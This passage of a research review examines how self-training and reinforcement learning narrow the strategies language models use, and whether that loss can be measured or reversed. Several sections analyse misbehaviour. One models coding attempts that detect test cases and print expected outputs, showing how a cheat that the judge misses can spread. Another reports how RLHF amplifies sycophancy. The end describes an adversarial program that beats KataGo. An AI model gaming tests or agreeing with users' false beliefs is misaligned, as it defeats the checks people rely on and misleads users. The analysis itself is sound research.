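Before training, the model's eight attempts at a Python test problem were almost always eight different strings. Later in training, all eight were identical on every problem, with all five seeds. The repeated string was wrong on about two thirds of the problems, so the model had lost variety in its mistakes as well as in its correct strategies.

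A few dozen updates, covering at most about an eighth of the training problems, were enough to remove the variety in the model's answers to problems it had never seen. This is evidence against treating each prompt as its own small population.

### Frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and open-weight models without training them. On average, the effective number of strategies ranged from 1.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models solved nearly all the problems in four of the five tasks, so a lack of correct answers doesn't explain the low figures. For one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, even 512 attempts per problem left many known strategies unseen.

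These measurements can't show that RLVR caused the concentration, because the developers' earlier checkpoints weren't available for comparison. Some of the concentration comes from the standard MathIR prompt, which contains guidance about the solution. With neutral wording, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 0.9 more strategies on average per set of eight correct attempts.

### Why fine-tuning can add variety at first

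Older experiments with repeated fine-tuning show a less steady decline. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) ran expert iteration on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using two sets of math word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. In each round, they sampled 96 solutions per training problem, kept the correct ones and removed exact duplicates. They continued until accuracy stopped improving, which took up to about five rounds.

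One measure of diversity counted two solutions as different if their text differed at all, and the other only if their sequences of calculations differed. Both measures rose over the first two rounds. After that, the variety of calculations leveled off or fell slightly, while the text of the 13B model's solutions kept getting more varied, until nearly every sample was unique after four rounds.

In the Wright–Fisher model, expected diversity falls from the first round, because each generation replaces the previous one. The loop that Havrilla and colleagues ran departs from that model in several ways:

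- Accepted solutions stayed in the training set, so a strategy that was missing from one round's samples could still be in the data for the next.
- Each round started again from the pretrained model, so changes in the weights didn't build up.
- Removing duplicates reduced the weight of solutions that the model wrote many times in the same words.

The models also became much better at the task. The 13B model's first-try accuracy on SVAMP rose from 5% to 69%. A model that rarely reaches a correct solution can rarely show several correct methods, so learning the task can reveal variety faster than selection and drift remove it. The experiment didn't separate these explanations, but it shows that a self-training loop doesn't necessarily lose variety in every round.

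Repeated training on a fixed set of solutions can also reduce diversity, even when the model has no judge and no samples of its own to learn from. Havrilla and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on GSM8K's supplied solutions. After two passes over the data, the model produced an average of 3.7 different correct solutions in 96 attempts at a training problem, and after four passes it produced 2.9.

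### When the weights carry over

In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, for nine rounds of 500 steps, with 32 attempts per problem. Each round continued from the latest weights. When they selected responses by checking only the final answer, the proportion of distinct equations among correct responses fell sharply.

A different measure, the probability of finding at least a given number of unique correct responses among the attempts, rose before it fell. This measure rises with accuracy, as pass@k does, while the proportion of correct responses that are distinct can fall as accuracy improves. Suppose a model's correct responses use two sets of equations, and training increases the number of correct responses from four to eight. If the model still uses the same two sets, the proportion drops from a half to a quarter even though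 the mix of strategies hasn't changed, so neither measure isolates that mix.

Zeng and colleagues also tried adding a process reward model as a second way to score solutions. The proportion of distinct equations then no longer showed the same decline. They suggest that checking only answers favors similar lines of reasoning, while scoring the steps selects a wider variety of good solutions.

Zeng and colleagues used the combined score only as a threshold and trained on every response above it, so it acted more like a pass/fail filter than like best-of-K training. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the theory that finely graded scores leave a single winner.

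### Does the data or the method cause the loss?

A released model usually goes through several kinds of training, and a self-training loop may account for only part of its lost variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from the same pretrained base:

- Think, which reasons at length before answering, first learned from about 2.3 million solutions by two other models. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through RLVR.
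- Instruct, which answers directly, started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint. It went through the same three stages with different data, including fine-tuning examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including math, code, summaries and stories. They measured how far apart the answers were as sentence embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

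| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Only the reinforcement learning stage repeatedly trains a model on its own outputs. Most of the Think model's loss of diversity came earlier, when it was trained to imitate text from two other models. The averages obscure some large losses. On GSM8K, the final stage of training the Instruct model removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

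Think and Instruct were trained with the same methods in the same order but lost diversity at different stages. Fine-tuning Instruct on broader data restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think's fine-tuning had removed. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level.

That conclusion is based on two training histories that differ in answer style and starting checkpoint as well as in the number of sources. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same checkpoint on the same number of examples in the same style, using two teachers in one run and ten in another.

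RL-Zero's 93% is also weaker evidence for the safety of reinforcement learning than it looks. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of its attempts right, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61%, and Think got 93%. If policy-gradient amplification drives the narrowing, a run that barely reduces the error rate should barely narrow the model. A fair comparison of the methods would require checkpoints with similar accuracy.

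Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On math, 57% to 64% of the drop remained. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% remained, but on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% did. Measuring variety across all outputs can therefore greatly overstate the loss of useful strategies.

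Karouzos and colleagues removed Think's reasoning before comparing its answers, so their results give little evidence about strategies inside the reasoning. Two different derivations followed by the same short explanation would look alike. They also found that making Think answer without reasoning did not restore the variety of its answers, which suggests that the narrowing lies in the weights and not in the reasoning format.

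### Agents that act over many steps

An agent's strategy includes its actions as well as its text. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: choosing between uncertain rewards (Bandit), pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), crossing slippery ice (Frozen Lake) and shopping on a simulated website (WebShop). Training lasted 100 to 200 rounds, with 16 attempts per round from each of eight starting situations.

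Early in the Bandit runs, the agents gave varied reasons for their choices. Later they repeated fixed phrases, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap. Performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. Performance on WebShop didn't collapse, perhaps because the model was already good at that task.

The spread of rewards often fell before the average reward did. When a model was trained on Frozen Lake with the PPO algorithm, the spread dropped sharply at round 40 and the average reward collapsed at round 90. In Sokoban, both fell near round 10, so the drop in spread gave no advance warning.

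The spread of rewards can miss differences in behavior. If each attempt earns either 0 or 1, the spread depends only on the success rate, so it is zero when every attempt succeeds, even if the agent uses ten different plans. Wang and colleagues used the spread mainly to detect unstable training, and it can still be useful for that. They found that training on only the half of the attempts that came from the situations with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse in Frozen Lake under PPO.

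Entropy can also be misleading. In some runs that collapsed, the entropy of the agent's output rose rapidly or moved erratically. An agent can also produce varied outputs for each input while ignoring its content. If an agent picks at random from the same ten stock explanations in every situation, its entropy for a given situation is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which suggests diverse output, but its reasoning is unrelated to the problem.

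Total entropy separates these cases when it is split into two parts:

entropy over all situations = average entropy within a situation + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one can tell about a situation from the reasoning it prompted. It is zero for the agent with ten stock explanations. An agent that gave one distinct, suitable explanation in each of ten equally common situations would have the same total entropy, but all of it would be mutual information. Measuring only the entropy within a situation would rank the first agent above the second.

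### When the model's own consensus is the judge

A majority vote rewards an answer for being common, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and a different answer 40% of the time, the first wins a vote among nine attempts about 73% of the time. Training on the winners would make the first answer more common, so it would be even more likely to win the next vote.

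Karouzos and colleagues evaluated majority votes but didn't train on them. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, the majority answer among 16 attempts was less accurate than a single most-likely answer for every model. Repeatedly training a model on those majority answers would tend to reinforce the misconceptions. The Python runs on ModeBench suggest that such errors might also spread to other questions, since updates on a few problems changed the model's behavior on all of them.

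### Rate, group size and winners

The loss is well established in language models, but these experiments only weakly test the more specific predictions. None compared the speed of the loss with the drift formula or measured the effective n.

The ModeBench figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B give a rough estimate of how far each update would have to move the policy for drift to reduce diversity by 99%. Across the five tasks, an average of about 16% of the Dr.GRPO groups contained both correct and incorrect attempts, which gives roughly 480 useful updates. Each would have to remove about 1% of the remaining diversity. Drift removes a fraction η²/n per update, where η is how far the policy moves toward the sample and n is the number of attempts that count. If n is between 4 and 16, η would have to be between 0.2 and 0.4.

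A single gradient step would then have to move the policy 20% to 40% of the way toward its sample on every problem in the task, which seems too much. A systematic effect such as policy-gradient amplification probably caused most of the diversity loss, though confirming this would require measuring the steps directly.

The evidence on K, the number of attempts per update, is also thin. d'Aliberti and colleagues raised K from 16 to 24 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and final pairwise diversity went from 0.004 to 0.008, with no clear difference on any task. But both runs had lost nearly all their diversity by then. Even if drift were the only cause, the larger group would have preserved only about 5% of the starting diversity instead of 1%. Extending training from eight passes to twelve had the same problem, because there was almost no diversity left to lose. A better test of K would compare the runs early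 in training.

We don't yet know whether the winning strategy is arbitrary in large models. The best evidence is still the controlled experiment by Lochab and colleagues. When the strategies started with equal shares, the winner was random. Otherwise, the strategy with the largest initial share won. On ModeBench, four attempts from each of two frontier models contained more distinct strategies, on average, than eight attempts from one of them. Different models therefore settle on partly different strategies, but they also differ in their training data and design, so chance may not be the reason.

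d'Aliberti and colleagues ran five seeds per condition from the same starting model but reported how concentrated the strategies became, not which ones won. They have released the trained checkpoints for each seed, so other researchers could check whether the same strategy won every time.

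## Which rare behaviors are lost, and can they come back?

A rare behavior has few copies in each round's sample, so drift is more likely to eliminate it than a common one. Whether it survives also depends on the judge, which may treat it like any other behavior, favor it, penalize it, undervalue it, or never score a task that calls for it.

### Behaviors that the sample misses

When the judge is neutral, the main danger is that no attempt in a batch uses the rare strategy. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a GRPO update changes the policy without any example of a particular rare strategy. If an attempt is correct with probability c, and is correct and uses the rare strategy with probability p, then for K attempts:

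probability of an update that misses it = (1 − p)^K − (c − p)^K − (1 − c)^K

The first term is the probability that no attempt uses the strategy. The other two remove the groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because those groups provide no training signal in GRPO.

On the farm problem, half of all attempts are correct, and 5% of all attempts are correct table solutions. The probability that a group produces an update but contains no correct table solution is 45% for groups of K = 2 attempts, 66% for K = 8 and 19% for K = 32. Medium-sized groups have the highest probability because very small groups often produce no update and large groups usually include a table solution.

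Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible outputs, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct output rose at every group size. At intermediate group sizes, however, most of the probability originally spread across the correct outputs became concentrated on a few of them.

A strategy missing from the batch becomes less likely relative to the correct strategies in it, but its own share can still rise. Suppose the eight farm attempts include three equation solutions, one supposition, four failures and no tables. If all four failures give the same common wrong answer, the update takes a lot of probability away from that answer, and some of it goes to the table strategy. If the failures are four different rare answers, the update frees little probability and the table strategy's share falls.

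In machine translation, a rare form disappeared even though no judge was selecting outputs. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes experiments in which translation systems rendered the English word "president" as the masculine *président* far more often than as the feminine *présidente*. The feminine plural *présidentes* vanished under iterative training. The systems also favored frequent forms, so chance was probably not the only cause.

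A strategy can disappear this way even if it passes the judge more often than the others. On the farm problem, a model might divide the 56 legs into 28 pairs and subtract one pair for each of the 20 animals, leaving one extra pair for each of the eight cows. Suppose this method passes 95% of the time and the others pass 90%. Kimura's formula gives a single copy in a large sample only about a 10% chance of eventually replacing the other methods.

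A useful strategy has more chances to take over if the model keeps rediscovering it. If one new, independent copy appears each round, the probability that at least one of 20 copies takes over is about 89%. A useful strategy is therefore much more likely to be lost if the model found it through an unusual line of reasoning that it rarely repeats.

### Behaviors that the judge scores down

Developers want some behaviors to disappear, such as a coding model writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected outputs. Suppose 10% of attempts cheat this way, the judge catches 90% of them, and honest attempts pass 80% of the time. Each round then divides the ratio of cheating to honest attempts by eight, and after three rounds only about 0.02% of attempts cheat.

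That calculation assumes that the judge's misses are random. If the judge instead always misses one particular form of cheating, that form passes every time, while selection removes the cheating that the judge can detect. If the missed form starts at 1% of attempts and the honest pass rate stays at 80%, its ratio to honest attempts grows by 25% per round, and it makes up about half of all attempts after 20 rounds.

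Repeatedly training a model on its own selected outputs can also remove valuable behaviors that the judge underrates. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, preference training can make the majority's favorite answer a far larger share of the model's outputs than the share of people who prefer it.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A standard reward model turns this split into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the language model starts by giving A and B equal probability, training with a KL penalty of strength β changes the ratio of A to B to 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, that reproduces the 60:40 split. With β = 0.1, A gets about 98% of the probability and B gets about 2%, even though 40% of people prefer B.

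Human raters can also undervalue an answer because it is unusual. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias, a systematic preference for familiar text. A reward model trained on such ratings could give a correct proof a lower score because it is unfamiliar.

### Behaviors needed only outside training

Some behaviors are useful only in situations that the training tasks don't contain, so the judge gives no credit for them, and even a small disadvantage compounds over rounds. Suppose double-checking never changes an answer on the training problems but makes 1% of attempts fail by exceeding the length limit. The ratio of attempts that double-check to those that don't falls by 1% per round, and after 200 rounds it is about 13% of its original value.

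Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", are the best-documented case of a lost behavior. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied a method in which a model is its own teacher. One copy of the model is given the problem and its solution. Another is given only the problem, writes an answer, and is trained to match the first copy's next-token probabilities at each point in that answer.

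A teacher model that is given the solution is likely to express less doubt. Kim and colleagues counted how often ten markers of uncertainty appeared in the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, to 100 difficult math problems. Its responses averaged 183 markers and about 13,000 tokens without the solutions, but 9 markers and 1,900 tokens with them. The shorter length explains only part of the drop, since the rate also fell from 14 to about 5 markers per 1,000 tokens.

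They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Training on responses written without the solution lowered accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on responses written with the solution lowered it to 20.2%. All the training responses were correct, so checking their answers would not have revealed the problem.

The two training sets also differed greatly in length, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues penalized the ten markers during GRPO, even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, although less than under self-distillation. This is evidence that expressing doubt contributes to accuracy, but the penalty also applied to ordinary uses of words such as "check" and "likely".

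Repeated training made the loss worse. When the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, responses shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop in which the student's growing confidence makes the teacher more confident, which in turn reinforces the student's confidence.

The harm from self-distillation depended on the range of tasks. In chemistry, where the training and test questions came from the same six types, it made answers shorter and more accurate. In math, it did well during training when there were up to 128 problems but fell behind GRPO with 512. The smallest training sets did the most damage on unfamiliar math problems. Expressing doubt was mostly unnecessary on a few familiar problems, so training could reduce it with little harm, but the model needed it on other problems.

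Ordinary GRPO increased the number of doubt markers in the DeepSeek model but reduced it in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on. The main cause was therefore probably the teacher's access to the solution. STaR's hints, which let a model reason backward from a known answer, might have a similar effect.

*Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a more severe failure on the base version of Qwen3-8B, whose score fell to zero within 20 steps of self-distillation. The model's responses also became much longer, so a loss of doubt may not fully explain the failure.

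### Failed attempts and corrected mistakes

A filter that keeps only successes removes the record of what didn't work. Riis distinguishes learning to reproduce a finished product, such as a proof or a working program, from learning the process that leads to it. Removing dead ends can help a model learn to reproduce the product. But in debugging, proof search and scientific exploration, the failures and intermediate steps can themselves be informative.

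A pass/fail judge accepts attempts in which the model corrects a mistake before giving its final answer. On the farm problem, a model might guess seven cows, count only 54 legs, and correct the answer to eight. The final answer passes, so the training set includes both the mistake and its correction. Suppose 80% of attempts are correct from the start, 10% contain a corrected mistake and 10% fail. Attempts with a corrected mistake then make up about 11% of the accepted attempts, up from 10% of all attempts.

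Best-of-8 training with a judge that prefers clean solutions has the opposite effect. A corrected attempt can be selected only if none of the eight attempts was correct from the start, which happens about three times in a million. The model would almost never train on a correction, even though more than half of the batches contained one.

### Traits that rise with the winners

A judge can also change how common a trait is without scoring it. A trait can spread because it often appears in high-scoring attempts, just as a neutral gene variant can spread because it sits near a beneficial one on the same chromosome.

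Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of this effect. For best-of-K selection:

change in a trait's frequency = K × covariance of the trait and U^(K−1)

U is the fraction of the model's attempts that score no higher than the given one, so the best attempt has U = 1. The formula is the Price equation with K × U^(K−1) as the training weight. With K = 8, an attempt at the median has a weight of 0.06, while one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8. The result therefore depends on how common the trait is among the very best attempts.

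Suppose a habit such as ending with a compliment appears in 20% of the top-scoring tenth of attempts and 10% of the rest, or 11% overall. In batches of eight, the winner comes from the top tenth 57% of the time, so the habit's frequency rises to 15.7% in one round.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty, where an attempt's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Mild selection can make a trait rarer even when strong selection makes it more common. This can happen when attempts with the trait score lower on average but a few of them score very high.

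The researchers tested the theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They added a mistaken belief to each question, generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts, making corrections rarer, and made corrections more common on the others.

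The covariance doesn't show why agreement scores higher. Raters may like agreement itself, in which case the reward model selects it directly. Or they may like politeness, and agreement rises with it because agreeing responses tend to be more polite. Comparing equally polite responses that differ in agreement would help separate these explanations.

### What happens to grammar without a judge

Some traits rise and others fall even when nothing scores the outputs. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, repeatedly trained five small models on their own text. Each round used 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, and none of the text came from people. Liu tracked 17 features of English and gave each a depth, the number of nested grammatical relations it requires. The changes after ten rounds of training were:

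| Depth | Examples | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "however", "perhaps", dashes | +25% | +345% |
| 1 | starting a sentence with "but" | −10% | +51% |
| 2 | questions, passive verbs | −47% | −3% |
| 3 | the subjunctive | −53% | +4% |

In GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" more than doubled, while question marks fell by 92% and passive verbs by 56%. Common measures of complexity would not have shown this loss, because vocabulary became more varied and the average depth of sentence diagrams increased by 45%.

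Random drift can't explain changes this large. In a similar sample from GPT-2, passive verbs appeared about 5.6 times per 1,000 tokens, so each round's training text would contain over 4,000 of them. Over ten rounds, chance would typically change their frequency by only about 5%. A more likely cause is a systematic bias in how the models generated or learned from the text. The software allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step and penalized repetition.

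Liu argues that depth determines which features disappear. Across the five models, depth predicted decline (rank correlation 0.54) better than starting frequency did (0.23). When Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text instead, the pattern was absent. But the result for GPT-2 alone was not statistically significant, and three shorter runs with different random seeds gave correlations of only 0.09 to 0.18.

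Exclamation marks are also an exception, because they have a depth of 0 but fell by 99%. Liu attributes the fall to their low starting rate of 1.0 per 1,000 tokens, but hedging words started at a similar rate (1.2) and rose by 44%.

The deeper features barely declined in the largest model, so the evidence for a difference between surface and deep features is stronger than the evidence for a general collapse of deep grammar. Expressions of doubt became more common in Liu's loop but rarer under self-distillation, so depth alone doesn't determine what happens to a feature.

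### Three meanings of "lost"

Losing a strategy can mean that the model assigns it zero probability, that it is too rare to appear in a practical sample, or that the model's weights no longer contain the ability to use it.

A strategy's probability rarely falls to exactly zero, because a language model gives every possible next token some probability. It becomes zero only if the software excludes unlikely tokens, as it did in Liu's experiment. When a strategy is missing from 512 independent attempts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.6%. For this reason, d'Aliberti and colleagues limit their claims to the concentration they observed in samples.

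Their largest test collected 512 attempts from GPT-5.6 Sol on each of 480 ModeBench problems, for a total of 245,760 responses. The average number of strategies found per problem varied by task:

- On the hardest Python problems in the test, it was 1.3 out of about 355 known strategies.
- On the harder MathIR problems, it was about 1 out of at least 5.
- On PantryPlan, it was between 4.9 and 6.9 out of about 16 or 17.

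The rate at which extra attempts reveal new strategies gives an estimate of how common the unseen ones are. On the harder Python problems, going from 256 to 512 attempts revealed at most 0.07 new strategies per problem, so all the unseen strategies together account for fewer than one attempt in 3,000. On PantryPlan, the same increase revealed 0.6 to 0.7 new strategies, so some of the missing ones were uncommon rather than lost.

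Further training of the same kind is unlikely to bring a very rare strategy back. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem per update, a strategy it uses once in 10,000 attempts appears about once every 625 updates on that problem. The training runs by d'Aliberti and colleagues visited each problem only eight times. If such a strategy does recover, it will probably be through what the model learns from other problems.

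### Recovery without retraining

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. d'Aliberti and colleagues varied the temperature of GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning turned off, and gave it eight attempts at each problem. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the average number of strategies beyond the first rose from 0.02 to 0.35 per problem. Accuracy fell from 62% to 56%, because unlikely wrong tokens also became more probable.

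The loss in accuracy can be much larger. For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced accuracy from 97% to 21%, and most responses reached the length limit. Changing the temperature did little to increase diversity in the small Qwen2.5-0.5B model after Dr.GRPO training. Across six settings from 0.5 to 2, its pairwise diversity never exceeded 0.021 on any task where it could be measured.

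Combining four attempts from each of two models recovers some strategies that one of them rarely uses. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested 21 pairs of models, comparing each mixed set with eight attempts from each model alone. Every mixed set contained more strategies than the average of the two single-model sets, by 0.12 to 0.27 per problem. Only ten contained more than both single-model sets, so replacing half of the more varied model's attempts with the narrower model's often didn't help. Pooling attempts also doesn't make either model more varied.

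Changing the prompt can reveal strategies that repeated sampling misses. On the harder MathIR problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found almost nothing new between 256 and 512 attempts, but the prompt without hints produced more strategies in only eight correct attempts, so the model could still use them. The same prompt change recovered no strategies in the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B models, although it isn't clear that they ever had other MathIR strategies to lose.

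In verbalized sampling, a user asks a model to list several responses and their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then drawing one from the list. The list can include jokes that the model would almost never produce if asked for only one.

This works because a model can describe options that it rarely chooses. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites experiments by Jang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models kept giving the same answer when asked to draw at random from a distribution. The same models described the distribution correctly in a single response. Their draws moved further from the target distribution at every stage of training after pretraining.

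*Sample What You Say* also notes that researchers have tested verbalized sampling mainly on general diversity and on distributions that the model already has. Naming a method is also easier than using it. A model might name the table method for the farm problem and then fill in the table incorrectly, so a test of recovery has to check the solutions.

### Recovery by fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. They used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small number of added weights. They measured the probability that two answers to the same question match, which is one minus pairwise diversity.

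Before this training, the median match probability for three of the four models was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough human data, it came close to the human level for all four models on all three surveys. In a second experiment, which used human solutions to programming problems, some models were initially more varied than the programmers and others less varied. Training moved both groups toward the programmers' level.

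A model can match the human level of variety without recovering the same strategies. Two models can have the same match probability while giving entirely different answers. Rare strategies barely affect this measure, so they could still be missing. The human data also included examples of the varied answers, so the models may have learned them anew rather than recovered them.

If a strategy reappeared after averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, that would be even weaker evidence that the later model had kept it, because the strategy could have come from the earlier checkpoint.

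### What would prove a real loss?

A language model, unlike a particle filter, may keep most of what it needs for a strategy it no longer uses, because choosing a method and carrying it out are partly separate. Training might reduce the probability of starting the farm problem with a table from 10% to 0.01% while barely changing the weights that fill in the table. Other tasks, such as reading a spreadsheet, may also keep those weights in use. But nothing protects the weights, so later training can still overwrite them.

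To check whether the later model retains the table method, researchers could take correct table solutions from an earlier checkpoint and calculate each token's probability under the later model. If only the opening tokens had become unlikely, the later model could probably still use the method. Researchers could then supply the opening line and check whether the later model finishes the solution as accurately as the earlier checkpoint did.

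A model that fails these tests might still have the ability but be hard to prompt to use it. A stronger test would measure how quickly the model relearns the ability. This requires a comparison with models that never learned it, and almost every pretrained model has seen tables, so researchers would need to invent a new method. They could teach the method to half of the copies of a model, then run the same self-training loop on all the copies until none of them used it. They would then fine-tune every copy on the same few examples of the method. If the copies that had once known the method learned it no faster than the others, that would be good evidence that self-training had erased it from the weights.

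## Does the narrowing make an agent less robust?

An agent is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. Losing a strategy makes an agent less robust only if that strategy would have worked in some situation where its remaining strategies fail.

### The worst-case argument

Lochab and colleagues give the argument for harm a precise form. Suppose a model is always correct and divides its attempts among several correct strategies. Then the world changes, and some of those strategies stop working. For example, a software update might remove a function that one way of writing a program depends on. They prove that if the change hits the model's most common strategies, an even spread keeps more probability on working strategies than any other policy:

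worst-case share that still works = 1 − (strategies disabled / correct strategies)

With four strategies, the most common one always has a share of at least 25%, and the two most common have at least 50% between them. Only an even spread keeps these shares at their minimum, so it loses least when they disappear. The worst-case results for three policies are:

| Shares of the four strategies | One disabled | Two disabled | Three disabled |
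|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 70%, 20%, 8%, 2% | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the change is equally likely to disable any one of the four strategies, variety makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't improve the average. All three policies keep 75% on average. The even spread keeps exactly 75% every time, while the policy with a single strategy keeps everything three times out of four and loses everything otherwise.

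The theorem also assumes that all correct strategies are equally good. Suppose instead that one succeeds 95% of the time and the other three 80%. A model that uses all four equally often then succeeds about 84% of the time, so protection against a change that may never happen lowers its success rate in ordinary conditions by 11 percentage points.

Retraining would reduce the damage too. If the 70% strategy stopped working, one round with a pass/fail judge and a large sample would turn the remaining 20:8:2 split into shares of 67%, 27% and 7%. A model that matched those shares exactly would be fully correct again. The policy with a single strategy would have no passing attempts to learn from.

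Finally, the theorem assumes the agent gets only one attempt, so it can't notice a failure and switch strategies. If it had eight independent attempts and could recognize success, the 70:20:8:2 policy would still succeed 94% of the time after losing its main strategy, while a 97:1:1:1 policy would succeed only 22% of the time. Moderate narrowing therefore does little harm to an agent that can retry, but extreme narrowing does a lot.

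Lochab and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on ordinary math benchmarks, where no strategy had stopped working, so those experiments don't test the theorem.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar problems

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, measured both diversity and performance on unfamiliar problems. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the supplied solutions to GSM8K's grade-school word problems, then ran rounds in which the model wrote 50 solutions per problem. They compared three ways of training the model in these rounds, which were fine-tuning it on its correct solutions, using DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and alternating between the two. Accuracy on GSM8K's test problems started at 61.8% and peaked at 68.9% with fine-tuning, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the alternating method.

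Diversity fell with all three training methods, whether Wu and colleagues compared word sequences, meanings or equations. They also tested the models on algebra problems from the harder MATH benchmark. Accuracy fell over the rounds with repeated fine-tuning and with the alternating method but rose with DPO, so losing diversity was not enough to make a model worse at unfamiliar problems.

Wu and colleagues object that DPO improved mainly on easy problems, to the detriment of hard ones. They cite a growing accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels, measured as a fraction of accuracy on the easiest level. But this measure can grow while both levels improve. If accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the measure would grow from 0.80 to 0.82.

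Wu and colleagues also ran the alternating method on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Diversity fell again, but this time accuracy on MATH rose. The larger model was also trained with low-rank adaptation, so its size may not be the only reason for the different result. They write only that the loss of diversity "may be the bottleneck" for unfamiliar problems.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, reported larger losses. They fine-tuned three models on their own correct GSM8K solutions and tested them on two other sets of math problems. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

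| Model | GSM8K | SAT Math | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +9.3 | −18.8 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | +5.3 | −15.6 | −9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −4.5 | −25.0 | −4.1 |

The SAT figures are less reliable than they look. All three are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test had only 32 questions and that Llama2-7B answered six fewer correctly. The 1.5B model also got worse at the problems it trained on, so its losses elsewhere may reflect general damage from training.

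Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop in performance on unfamiliar tests to memorization. In a Qwen2.5-1.5B model, self-training changed the middle layers most, while the early and late layers of a related math model contributed most to solving MATH problems. Merging the trained weights with the original ones usually restored performance on the unfamiliar tests. This result fits their explanation, but merging could also restore lost strategies, so it doesn't rule out a role for reduced diversity.

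Another experiment suggests that the drop doesn't require the self-training loop. When Llama2-7B learned from a stronger model's solutions instead of its own, its accuracy on MAWPS still fell from 64.1% to 55.1%.

Neither study shows that the loss of diversity caused the worse performance on unfamiliar problems. Researchers could test this by training two models to the same accuracy on the same problems, one with a method that preserves diversity and one with a method that doesn't, and comparing them on unfamiliar problems.

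### Superhuman Go programs with a simple weakness

Game-playing programs have run a similar loop for much longer. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its play is scored by the result of each game, and a search that looks several moves ahead finds better moves for the network to imitate.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs can beat the attacker. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

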